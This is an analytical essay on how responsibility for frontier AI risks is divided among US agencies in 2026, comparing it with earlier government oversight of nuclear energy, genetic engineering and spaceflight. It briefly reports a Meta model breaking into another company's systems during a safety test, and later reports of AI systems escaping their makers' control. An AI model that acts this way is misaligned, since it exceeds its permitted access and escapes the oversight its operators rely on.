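# Who in Government Is Responsible for the Risks of Advanced AI?

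## What does it mean for a government to own a risk?

In the United States, several departments, agencies and White House offices share responsibility for the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. These risks come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models, so no department became responsible for the risks by developing the technology. Congress has not put any one agency in charge, and presidents have divided the work by order.

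Suppose a frontier developer finds, weeks before release, that its new model can break into hospital networks without human help. Which federal official must the company tell, and which official may act? One candidate is CAISI, an AI testing center within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is industry's "primary point of contact" in government, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's latest name. Another is the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model" under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The same order has the Treasury run a clearinghouse for software flaws.

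But the order makes participation voluntary for the company. In a statement that PBS carried, the White House said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." The NSA director's decision doesn't stop a release either, because the order says it can't be read as authorizing a mandatory license or permit. An official who wanted to block the model would have to find an older law that applied.

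The details are hard to check from outside. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the rules it finalized in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that various administration officials, not a single agency, would run the reviews. It is also unclear whether the process would apply if the model's dangerous ability were in biology. The order's benchmark measures cyber abilities, while the unpublished rules reportedly refer to national security risks in general, a term Nolan's source said nobody has clearly defined.

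### Five tests of ownership

A public body owns a risk when it has the duty to deal with it, the legal power to act, the information to know when to act, the staff to do the work, and someone to answer to if it fails. This is a stricter standard than being the lead agency, which directs other agencies' work on a matter but may have no legal power of its own over the companies concerned.

Aviation safety is a useful comparison, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) passes all five tests.

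The FAA's duty comes from an act of Congress. Under the text on govinfo, the government's online library of laws, the agency's Administrator "shall promote safe flight of civil aircraft." The word "shall" matters because an agency whose statute reads "may" can usually decline the work.

Legal power means being able to make a private company do something or stop doing it. The FAA exercises this power mostly through certificates, and the chapter published by govinfo (2011) lists several kinds. A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, a production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building to that design, and an airworthiness certificate approves the individual plane. An airliner cannot legally fly without its certificates, even if its maker disagrees with the agency's reasoning.

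An agency also needs companies to report problems that it doesn't know to ask about. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* explains what manufacturers must report, to whom and when. The underlying rule, in the Government Publishing Office's edition (GPO 2014), gives a company 24 hours to send its report to the certification office for its region. The rule also addresses overlap between agencies by exempting failures that a manufacturer has already reported under the accident rules of the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body that investigates crashes. No comparable federal rule specifies which discoveries a frontier AI developer must report, to which office, or by when.

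The fourth test is whether the agency has staff who can understand the reports it receives. The FAA passes this test because its certification offices have engineers who know aircraft. But it delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' own employees, so an agency can pass and still depend on the industry it regulates.

The Administrator answers for the FAA. The president appoints the Administrator with the Senate's consent, according to the statute text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Aviation Administration*. An older version, in OpenJurist's *49 USC 106*, also sets a five-year term and has the Administrator report directly to the Secretary of Transportation. A congressional committee that wants to know why something went wrong therefore has a particular person to summon.

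An agency can own a risk and still fail to control it. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 then killed 346 people. But because the FAA was responsible for certifying the plane, investigators knew whose approval they had to examine.

An office can easily pass one of these tests and fail another, so it helps to keep them separate. CAISI has knowledge of the models and some of Washington's best technical staff, but no one in the federal government or at the frontier developers is legally required to listen to them, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. An export-control office is in nearly the opposite position. It has real power over companies, but under laws that Congress wrote mainly with other goods in mind. It can also be unclear whom an office answers to. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently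 asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The tests don't require one owner for every risk. One agency could own the biological risks of AI and another the cyber risks, as long as each had all five elements for its own risks.

### The risks at issue

Five kinds of risk come up most often in discussions of frontier AI:

- Cyberattack: a model finds flaws in software and exploits them, or helps an attacker do so, faster than defenders can make repairs.
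- Biological and chemical weapons: a model supplies the expertise that a would-be attacker lacks, such as how to grow a pathogen or make a nerve agent.
- Theft of models: a foreign state or a competitor copies the files that make up a trained model, or imitates the model by training another one on large numbers of its answers (distillation).
- Loss of control: an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop or correct.
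- Rapid AI-driven AI research: AI systems do so much of the work of building their successors that abilities grow faster than companies or governments can test them.

Government documents treat some of these risks more directly than others. According to NIST's page on CAISI, the center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks," such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's memorandum of June 5, covers distillation and directs several agencies to help willing companies protect their models. It also calls for controllable AI, but in reference to systems that the national security agencies use themselves.

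The risks also overlap more than a list suggests. In August 2026 Nolan relayed a report that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, after a contractor's mistake gave it access to the internet. The effect was a cyber intrusion, but the cause was closer to a small loss of control. The contractor stressed that the model had not escaped its test environment. An agency with a mandate for cyberattacks might reasonably claim such a case or consider it someone else's responsibility.

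### Statutes, directives and voluntary agreements

Whether a body passes the tests depends a great deal on the kind of document behind its role.

A statute is an act of Congress. It can impose duties on private companies, set penalties and authorize spending, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Statutory authority is the power that such an act gives to an agency. For example, a June 2026 bill text on AI testing from the House Science Committee (2026) says the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish" an AI center within NIST no later than 60 days after the bill becomes law. CAISI already exists, but no statute sets out its responsibilities, and a hostile administration could abolish it. According to Transformer, the bill would mostly let the center continue its current work, with more stability and slightly more money. The center would therefore gain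 a statutory duty but no power over developers.

A president can use a directive, meaning an executive order or a national security memorandum, to tell agencies how to use the powers and money they already have, but not to give them new ones. When President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court stopped him because neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed it. The last section of the White House's June 2026 executive order reflects this limit by requiring agencies to carry the order out "consistent with applicable law" and within the money available. The section also says that the order does not give anyone a right to sue the government for neglecting it.

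Presidents can issue and revoke directives quickly. President Biden signed the main memorandum on AI and national security, NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. Less than twenty months later, a single sentence of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interpreted the change as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

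The executive branch can still regulate a company's actions when an existing law gives it the authority. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Until then, the department's AI export work had centered on hardware, such as chips and the machines that make them.

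Voluntary agreements require only a willing company, not a new law from Congress or an old statute. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The framework under the June order is also voluntary. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. An agency can learn a lot quickly this way, but it cannot compel a company to take part or to act on the results.

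Lawyers think such promises have some legal weight. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to confirm that these match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, presumably because inconsistencies could look like deception.

### The federal bodies involved

Horizon's guide covers most of the bodies that matter here. Those in or close to the White House are:

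- The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, runs the president's staff and has been a central figure in decisions on AI security.
- The National Security Council is the president's in-house forum for national security policy.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, with a few dozen staff, coordinates federal policy on cybersecurity.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on science and technology.
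- The Office of Management and Budget oversees agencies' spending and issues guidance on their own use of AI.
- The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, coordinates federal AI efforts and reports to the president and the chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The departments and agencies are:

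- The Treasury Department has long worked to protect banks and the rest of the financial sector, including from cyberattack.
- The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, buys AI for the armed forces and writes the rules on autonomous weapons.
- The NSA, which belongs to the Department of War, gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps to secure classified and military networks.
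- CAISI, which began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses.
- The Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, among them the nuclear weapons laboratories and the sites of some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.
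- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA and the CIA.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation leads federal investigations of computer intrusions.
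- The State Department handles AI matters with allies and other foreign governments.

### How agencies decide together

No official below the president commands everyone on that list, so the agencies have to settle joint questions among themselves. They traditionally do this through the National Security Council. Agency staff meet in working-level committees, and what they cannot resolve goes up to the agencies' deputy heads, then to the cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The council does not acquire the agencies' legal powers. If the decision is to restrict an export, for example, the Commerce Department still has to issue the restriction.

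A directive can also set out its own arrangement, in which case the wording matters a good deal. The frontier-model section of the White House order makes the departments of the Treasury, War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) jointly responsible for developing the cyber benchmark and the voluntary framework. They must work "in consultation with" the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, and "in coordination with" other agencies as appropriate. The section does not name the National Security Council or the national security adviser.

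By custom, an official who must consult another has to listen to that person but may then decide otherwise, while coordination suggests something closer to agreement. The order defines neither term, and it does not specify which of the three departments is responsible if their joint work goes badly. Responsibility for designating individual models is clearer, because the NSA director decides after consulting the others. But Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told PBS that the order was vague about how the government would choose the models.

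Agencies also cooperate far below this level, by lending one another experts. The TRAINS task force (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) started with people from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, under CAISI's leadership, it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its members can pool what they know about a model and warn their own departments. A member who thinks a release should be stopped still has to find an agency with the legal power to stop it.

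## Did earlier powerful technologies have a clear government owner?

One explanation for why AI risks have no clear owner in government is that the government takes charge of technologies it builds, but not those that companies build. Nuclear energy, genetic engineering and commercial spaceflight help test this explanation, because the government did nearly all the early work on nuclear energy but much less on some parts of genetic engineering and commercial spaceflight.

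### Nuclear energy

The U.S. Army ran the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress transferred the whole project, including its plants, weapons, patents and technical files, to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC also became the owner of all fissionable material in the country, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Private laboratories could hold some of this material with the commission's permission, but they could not own it.

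Congress did this before anyone knew much about the technology's future. In the act's first section, legislators acknowledged that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that they would have to revise the law.

On the five tests of ownership, the AEC of 1946 scores about as well as an agency can. A statute set out its duties. Its legal power covered everyone in the country, since making or using atomic equipment without a license was a crime. It got information from outsiders as well as from its own plants, because anyone who invented something useful for producing fissionable material had to report it to the commission, generally within 60 days, or describe it in a patent application. It could keep the Manhattan Project's staff while the FBI checked their backgrounds. Five Senate-confirmed commissioners answered for the results, and the president could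 remove any of them for neglect of duty. The AEC also could not license a civilian use of atomic energy until a report on that use had been before Congress for 90 days.

The act also specified who would settle disputes over military matters. A committee from the War and Navy departments could object to the AEC's decisions on those matters. If either department's secretary agreed with the committee, the dispute could go to the president, whose decision was final.

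In 1954 Congress opened nuclear energy to commercial power companies and gave the AEC the jobs of both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, according to *Our History*, from the NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors).

In 1974 regulation was still a small part of the AEC's work. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a report on the bill to break up the AEC, called the regulatory staff "weak and undernourished." In 1969 the AEC had spent $239 million on civilian reactors, of which $9 million, or under 4 percent, went to regulation. That share had risen to 14 percent by 1974, but only 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 employees worked on regulation. The commissioners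 were busy with development and left daily supervision of the industry to a Director of Regulation. The people who managed research on reactor safety worked for the development side. An internal AEC study had also found the protection of weapons-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft, partly because theft got less attention than reactor accidents.

Congress abolished the AEC that year. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and two successor agencies opened in January 1975. The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and the weapons program. The latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Congress acted partly out of concern about the AEC's conflicting duties and partly because President Nixon had asked for a single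 energy research agency during the fuel shortage of 1973.

The AEC was clearly responsible for the risks of nuclear power and still neglected some of them. The five tests don't detect this kind of failure at the start, because an agency can have a duty to protect the public and all the powers it needs to do so, while a second duty takes most of its money and its leaders' time.

### Genetic engineering

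In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut and rejoin DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an experiment could turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a history for Congress, explains that a panel of scientists called for a temporary halt to certain experiments. About 150 researchers then met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the meeting's recommendations into guidelines.

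NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines would apply to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. The agency could withhold money from a university that ignored them, but it could not enforce them against a company that paid for its own research. Other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to the scientists they funded, and most companies chose to comply.

An official note from the period, *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, acknowledged that no statute allowed the government to make privately funded laboratories follow the guidelines. To encourage them to comply, the government could offer faster processing of their patent applications if they certified that they were following the guidelines.

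In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new statute could extend the recombinant DNA guidelines to all research. Members of Congress then submitted 12 bills, and scientists and their organizations lobbied hard against them, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Donald Fredrickson, who was director of NIH at the time. Two major bills got through committee, but no bill came to a vote in either chamber. A milder bill in 1980, which would have required companies to notify the government of their work, also failed.

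Fredrickson was not sorry, because he thought rigid procedures would have made it harder to adjust the rules as scientists learned more. Scientists did learn that many experiments were safer than they had feared. Johnson records that NIH relaxed its requirements for a common laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* in January 1980 and exempted research with it in 1981. About 80 percent of studies used that strain. A strict licensing law from 1977 might have kept heavy precautions in place for longer. But the guidelines were also hard to change at first. NIH had issued the first version without a procedure for revising it, and Fredrickson admits that the rules were practically frozen for two and a half years.

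Once companies had products to sell, the government changed its approach. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) divided responsibility among existing agencies based on each product's use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed genetically engineered drugs and most foods, the Department of Agriculture handled plants and animal vaccines, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled microbes released as pesticides.

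Some products fell under more than one law, so the framework named a lead agency for them. For a bacterium engineered to kill crop pests, for example, the EPA would lead the review because the product is a pesticide. The Department of Agriculture would join if the bacterium could harm plants, and the FDA might have to enforce limits on residues in food. The agencies agreed to lend one another scientists and to make their reviews equally rigorous.

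The White House office said it did not ask Congress for a single biotechnology law because existing laws could protect the public sooner and the products had too many different uses for one statute. Critics doubted that the office had the authority to make these arrangements. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, objected that it had cited no legal authority for the first version of the framework, and argued that clarifying the policies behind federal laws was a job for Congress and the courts. The framework was also incomplete, since the EPA's requirements for some engineered microbes depended on a rule that the agency had not yet proposed.

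Still, the 1986 framework gave most commercial products a government owner, often one with fairly strong powers. The FDA, for example, could already keep an unsafe drug off the market, regardless of the technique used to make it. That power came from older law, and the framework could not give an agency authority over a product that no existing statute covered.

### Commercial spaceflight

Governments built the first space rockets, and private companies now launch many of their own. In the United States, a company needs a license from the FAA to launch a spacecraft or bring it back, and one from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to use radio frequencies. If the spacecraft will take images of the Earth, the company also needs a license from the Office of Space Commerce, part of the Commerce Department.

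For years, none of these agencies has had clear authority over newer activities in space. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) lists satellite servicing, manufacturing in space, private space stations, operations on the Moon and orbital computing as "outside of the existing legislative authorities." The FAA reviews a spacecraft before launch, and the FCC has rules on debris, but if one company's repair robot approaches another company's satellite, no agency is clearly responsible for approving and supervising the maneuver.

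The gap is awkward because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires the United States to authorize and continually supervise what its companies do in space. Congress has not assigned this duty to a particular agency for such missions.

Several administrations have tried to assign authority over novel space missions. In 2023 President Biden's National Space Council proposed splitting it, according to Payload's *Commerce Unveils One-Stop Licensing Proposal For Novel Space Missions*. President Trump ordered a new plan in August 2025, and the Commerce Department responded with a voluntary "Space Commerce Certification." A company would describe its mission and commit to a short set of requirements. The office would consult other agencies and approve the mission within 120 days if they raised no concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the process rests on a "presumption of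 approval," according to *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026).

By November 2026 the Office of Space Commerce had chosen the first companies for a pilot phase and was asking for comments on its application form, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page. The legal gap remains. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) argued in comments to the department that Congress has never authorized it to create a regulatory system for these missions, and that an executive order cannot grant that authority. The department says it needs no new authority because the scheme is voluntary.

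It also suggests a way to make the certificate enforceable. The FCC could waive its own debris rules for a company on the condition that the company obtain a certificate and comply with it. If the company broke its commitments, the FCC could act against it under the radio license. This could work for companies that join, but Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that the new step may increase uncertainty for companies instead of reducing it.

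The Office of Space Commerce bases its authority for the certification on laws that require it to help the space industry grow, so it would have a dual role like the AEC's, promoting these companies and deciding whether their missions are safe enough to certify.

### Does it matter who builds the technology?

The table applies the five tests to each case.

| Case | Duty | Legal power | Information | Staff | Someone to answer |
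|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, 1946 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power safety, 1974 | Yes, but with a competing duty to promote | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |
| DNA research, 1976 | For funded research | Over funded research | From funded research and volunteers | Yes | For funded research |
| Biotechnology products, 1986 | Yes, by use | Yes, with some gaps | Yes, mostly before sale | Yes | Yes, by use |
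| Launch, radio and imaging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Novel activities in orbit, 2026 | On the country, not on an agency | Only through other licenses | Mostly from volunteers | Enough for selected cases | For the voluntary scheme only |

Nuclear energy fits the idea that the state is responsible for the risks of what it builds. But even after the bomb was built, Congress had to pass a law to turn a secret army project into an agency with authority over everyone else's nuclear work.

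Privately built technologies can also have a clear government owner. Power companies, drug makers and rocket companies all develop their own products and need a federal agency's approval to operate or sell them. In these cases, whether a statute covers the activity is a better predictor of government ownership than who built the technology. For example, there is a statute for launching a satellite but no clear one for refueling it in orbit.

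Ownership is still easier to establish when the government builds the technology itself, because it starts out with experts and detailed knowledge and can write the law before there is an industry to object. In 1946 there were no private nuclear power companies to lobby against the AEC, whereas the DNA bills of 1977 met organized opposition from the scientists they would have covered. Nuclear energy was also unusually easy to control because it depends on a scarce material that officials can count and lock up. A trained AI model is a set of files that people can copy, so in this respect it is more like recombinant DNA, a technique that many laboratories could learn.

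### Building, buying and regulating

The government did not build frontier AI, but it does buy it. Could its contracts give it the knowledge and control it had over nuclear technology?

The Atomic Energy Commission also relied on contractors to run many of its plants, but Congress specified what every contract for producing fissionable material had to contain. The contractor had to send the commission whatever reports it asked for, submit to frequent inspections, and obey its safety and security rules. It could not subcontract any of the work without permission, and it had to keep employees away from secret data until the FBI had investigated them and the commission had cleared them.

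An agency that only buys access to an AI model is in a much weaker position. It sends requests to a finished model and gets answers back, while the company keeps the model and the computers that trained it. An ordinary purchase doesn't place an inspector in the company's laboratory, require background checks on the engineers who could copy the model's files, or oblige the company to report that a model still in training has behaved dangerously. The agency can test the model it has bought access to, but only after the company has decided how to build it.

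A government customer can try to negotiate for more, such as reports of serious incidents or background checks for staff on a classified project. The AEC had far more leverage because it owned the plants and no one else could legally buy what they made. An AI company with plenty of other customers can turn down terms it dislikes. NIH had the same difficulty in 1976, because the conditions it attached to its funding applied only to people who wanted the money.

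The government can regulate a company that sells it nothing. The NRC, for example, can require a power company to submit reports and allow inspections without buying its electricity. But a regulator starts with less knowledge than a builder and has to acquire it. In 1974, the Senate Committee on Government Operations saw this problem in a bill that would have left the new nuclear regulator dependent on outside contractors and the development agency for its safety research. The committee rewrote the bill to give the regulator its own research staff.

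## Why do agencies claim some new risks and avoid others?

Until Congress assigns a new risk by law, agencies have some freedom to claim it or avoid it. Since at least the 1960s, scholars have tried to explain how agencies use this freedom. Some think agencies compete for new work, while others point out that agencies often try to get rid of it.

### Territory, autonomy and reputation

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Anthony Downs assumed that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time. He argued that each agency tries to "stake out, defend, and expand" a territory of policy related to its work. Agencies' jobs depend on one another, so the boundaries are unclear and agencies often fight over the areas where they overlap. Downs thought these fights could be rational even when they look petty, because an agency that controls a neighboring policy is less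 exposed to other people's uncoordinated decisions. On this theory, agencies are likely to claim a new technology when it affects their existing work.

Downs also noticed that agencies sometimes avoid fights by keeping their policies narrow or by ignoring one another. No agency takes on certain jobs. Downs's example was eliminating organized crime, which would require an agency's staff to agree on goals more deeply than staff at most agencies can.

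The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that agencies are so eager to grow. His 1989 book *Bureaucracy* has many examples of agencies turning down work or money, according to a review by the policy consultant who writes as davekasten. The FBI did not want funding for narcotics investigations, because agents couldn't solve drug trafficking the way they could solve a kidnapping. The Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget. Social Security staff had welcomed longer hours when their job was getting checks to retired people, but once they also had to judge who was disabled enough for benefits, they missed deadlines and morale collapsed.

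Wilson thought agencies protect their autonomy and their usual way of working. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) explains that Wilson divided an agency's staff into operators, who do the front-line work, managers, who shield the operators from politics, and executives, who guard the agency's turf. Such an agency will readily accept work that its operators know how to do, but will resist work that brings more oversight, has no clear measure of success, or is likely to end in blame.

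Wilson explained the neglect of organized crime differently from Downs. According to the Kirkus review of his earlier book *The Investigators*, the FBI long preferred gangster cases to white-collar and syndicate crime, partly because its director, J. Edgar Hoover, wanted to keep agents away from temptation.

Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, argues that an agency's power depends on its reputation among legislators, courts, professional groups and the companies it deals with. Its leaders therefore look for work that shows what the agency does best and avoid work in which a public failure would damage its standing. An agency with a good reputation can also shape the laws it carries out. Post Office officials, for example, were the main force behind an anti-pornography law in 1873 and a law against lotteries in 1890, with support from prohibitionists and anti-vice societies.

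### Bargaining between agencies

Agencies want conflicting things, so somebody has to settle their disagreements. In *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), Graham Allison and Morton Halperin treated government policy as the result of bargaining between officials with different goals. The saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" sums up their view that officials' goals depend on their jobs. If they are right, we should be able to predict an official's position on AI fairly well from their job, and the final policy may be a compromise that nobody proposed.

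Allison's main case was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The CIA and the Air Force argued over which should fly spy planes over Cuba, and Allison partly blamed this argument for a ten-day delay in the flight that discovered the Soviet missiles.

Rival departments can also bargain over the design of a new agency. In *Flawed by Design*, Zegart studied the creation of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council in the late 1940s. The Navy, War, State and Justice departments wanted to protect their own intelligence offices, and the CIA began without the statutory authority it needed. Zegart's account suggests that a new AI agency would also start out weak if the departments that stood to lose from it helped write the law creating it.

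That outcome isn't inevitable, though, since the Atomic Energy Commission of the same period started out strong.

### Why an unfamiliar risk attracts few volunteers

Together, these theories suggest that agencies will be slow to claim a risk that has caused no disasters, has no budget line and has no organized group demanding action.

Past disasters matter because agencies build their routines around problems they have already met. In 1962 the Air Force had a plan for heavy bombing of Cuba together with an invasion, but none for attacking only the missiles, so for several days it talked about some 500 sorties when there were about 40 known missile sites. An agency that has never faced anything similar may have no plan at all.

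An agency that takes on a new risk without a budget line for it has to move money and staff from duties that Congress already checks on. The people who benefit from those duties will complain, and no group will thank the agency for the new work. Success is hard to show to a congressional committee because the result is that nothing happens, while the agency will be blamed for a failure.

Testing frontier models is a much more attractive job. It gives an agency early access to the most capable systems, which the agency may want for its own work, and results that officials can show to the president. An agency can also test a model without promising that it is safe.

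### Treasury's sudden entry

The Treasury did not play a major role in AI policy before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the chief executives of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, according to Horizon. He and Vice President JD Vance also questioned technology executives about the security of their models, and Bessent reportedly pushed for faster action to protect critical infrastructure as well as banks.

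This fits Downs's theory fairly well. A model that can break into computers threatens banks, which are the Treasury's traditional territory, and Bessent acted about two months before the June executive order gave the department a formal role. Wilson's theory can also explain part of it, because the Treasury already had an office that shared information about cyber threats with banks and helped coordinate their response to incidents.

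But the Treasury's new job went well beyond banks. Its clearinghouse works with operators of critical infrastructure in general, whose security is normally the concern of CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency. Going by Downs, we would expect CISA to defend its territory. Horizon's guide doesn't describe such a fight, but CISA might have been too weak to win one. According to the guide, the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

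None of the theories would have predicted the Treasury's role, and Horizon thinks few observers at the start of 2026 would have predicted it either. The Treasury's interest in banks easily explains in hindsight why it cared about hacking, but the same reasoning would have applied to the Department of Energy and power plants.

### The contest over model testing

CAISI's mandate was to lead evaluations of abilities that matter to national security, so in early 2026 it seemed the obvious agency to test frontier models. But the June order put the NSA's director in charge of designating models and gave CAISI's parent institute, NIST, only a consulting role. OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations.

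Both sides kept expanding their work over the summer. In July, NIST launched a program to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A month later, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the NSA's key role in the government's voluntary testing program and the agency's wish for much wider access.

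Allison and Halperin's theory predicts the NSA's position, since an intelligence agency has obvious uses for the best models. Carpenter's theory helps explain why others might accept that position, because the NSA has some of the government's strongest technical experts on cybersecurity. Wilson's theory fits less well, because judging American companies' products could draw a secretive agency into public disputes, and he says executives try to avoid that sort of attention. The NSA may have limited this problem by keeping details private, since its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

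The rivalry is easy to exaggerate. The NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. OpenAI was one of CAISI's most visible defenders, while there is little public evidence that Commerce officials defended it. The institute's new program may not compete with classified tests of hacking ability. Downs's point that agencies avoid fights by staying out of each other's way could fit this situation as well as his point about territory.

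CAISI is as weak as Zegart's theory predicts for a new agency with powerful neighbors. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and by November the center still had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its research, which makes it harder to build the reputation Carpenter thinks agencies need.

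However, the cause may differ from the one Zegart found. There is no public evidence that the NSA or any other department arranged for CAISI to be weak. Zegart also studied bodies that politicians and departments fought over while writing a law, but CAISI has no law of its own.

One of Zegart's agencies did recover from a poor start. The National Security Council began as an accidental result of political compromise, but several presidents used loopholes in its statute to build up its staff. Some people hope that CAISI's new informal ties to the White House will similarly bring it more prominence and money. Critics worry that the White House will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry.

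### Silence on loss of control

Horizon's guide goes through the government agency by agency and names no lead for loss of control. It comes closest when it suggests that DARPA, the military's research agency, might work on the technical side of keeping AI systems under control. CAISI's focus on "demonstrable risks" also makes it easier to leave out a danger people mostly expect in the future.

The theories would predict this for a risk with no disasters, budget or constituency, but it is weaker evidence for them than it looks. In Wilson's cases, agencies tried to refuse or give away a job that somebody had offered them. No public account shows a president or Congress offering an agency responsibility for loss of control and the agency turning it down. Officials might have stayed silent because they lacked legal power over developers, because they didn't take the risk seriously, or because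 they were working on it in secret.

The risk also became more visible during the summer. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc." An agency concerned with its reputation might have seen an opportunity in the growing public worry. Yet in September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. According to ABC News, the administration had not explained by early November how it would check whether they complied.

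If existing agencies don't want a job, the government could create an agency that does. Davekasten takes this lesson from Wilson and suggests new agencies modeled on the improvised intelligence services of World War II, but admits that Congress may not want to create them. Zegart's history suggests that even departments that didn't want the job could object to a new agency that needed some of their powers.

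### Did the White House decide?

All of this assumes that agencies had a large say in which risks they took on. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) argues that scholars like Allison understate presidents' responsibility. Presidents choose the heads of agencies, decide who has access to the Oval Office, influence budgets and can move tasks from one agency to another. An agency that wants to succeed therefore has to pay attention to what the president wants.

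Krasner also reexamined Allison's evidence. Officials in the missile crisis often did not take the positions that their jobs would suggest. The secretary of defense, for example, was much less warlike than the generals. The argument between the CIA and the Air Force could have caused only about five days of the ten-day delay in finding the missiles. An engine failure and bad weather caused the rest.

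Krasner conceded that agencies may carry out orders badly, as the Navy apparently did when President Kennedy told it to move its blockade closer to Cuba. He also conceded that agencies may set policy themselves when the president isn't interested.

The history of the June 2026 order mostly supports Krasner. According to Horizon, the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version. These people worked for or advised the president, and their process produced the division of testing between the NSA and Commerce.

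The NSA's experience also shows that an agency's wishes may count for little. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that in June parts of the agency lost access to one of the most capable models available.

The Treasury's entry is harder to classify because it fits both a theory about agencies and a theory about the president's advisers. Bessent ran a department with an interest in protecting banks, but he also took part in White House meetings with Wiles and Anthropic about how to respond to Mythos.

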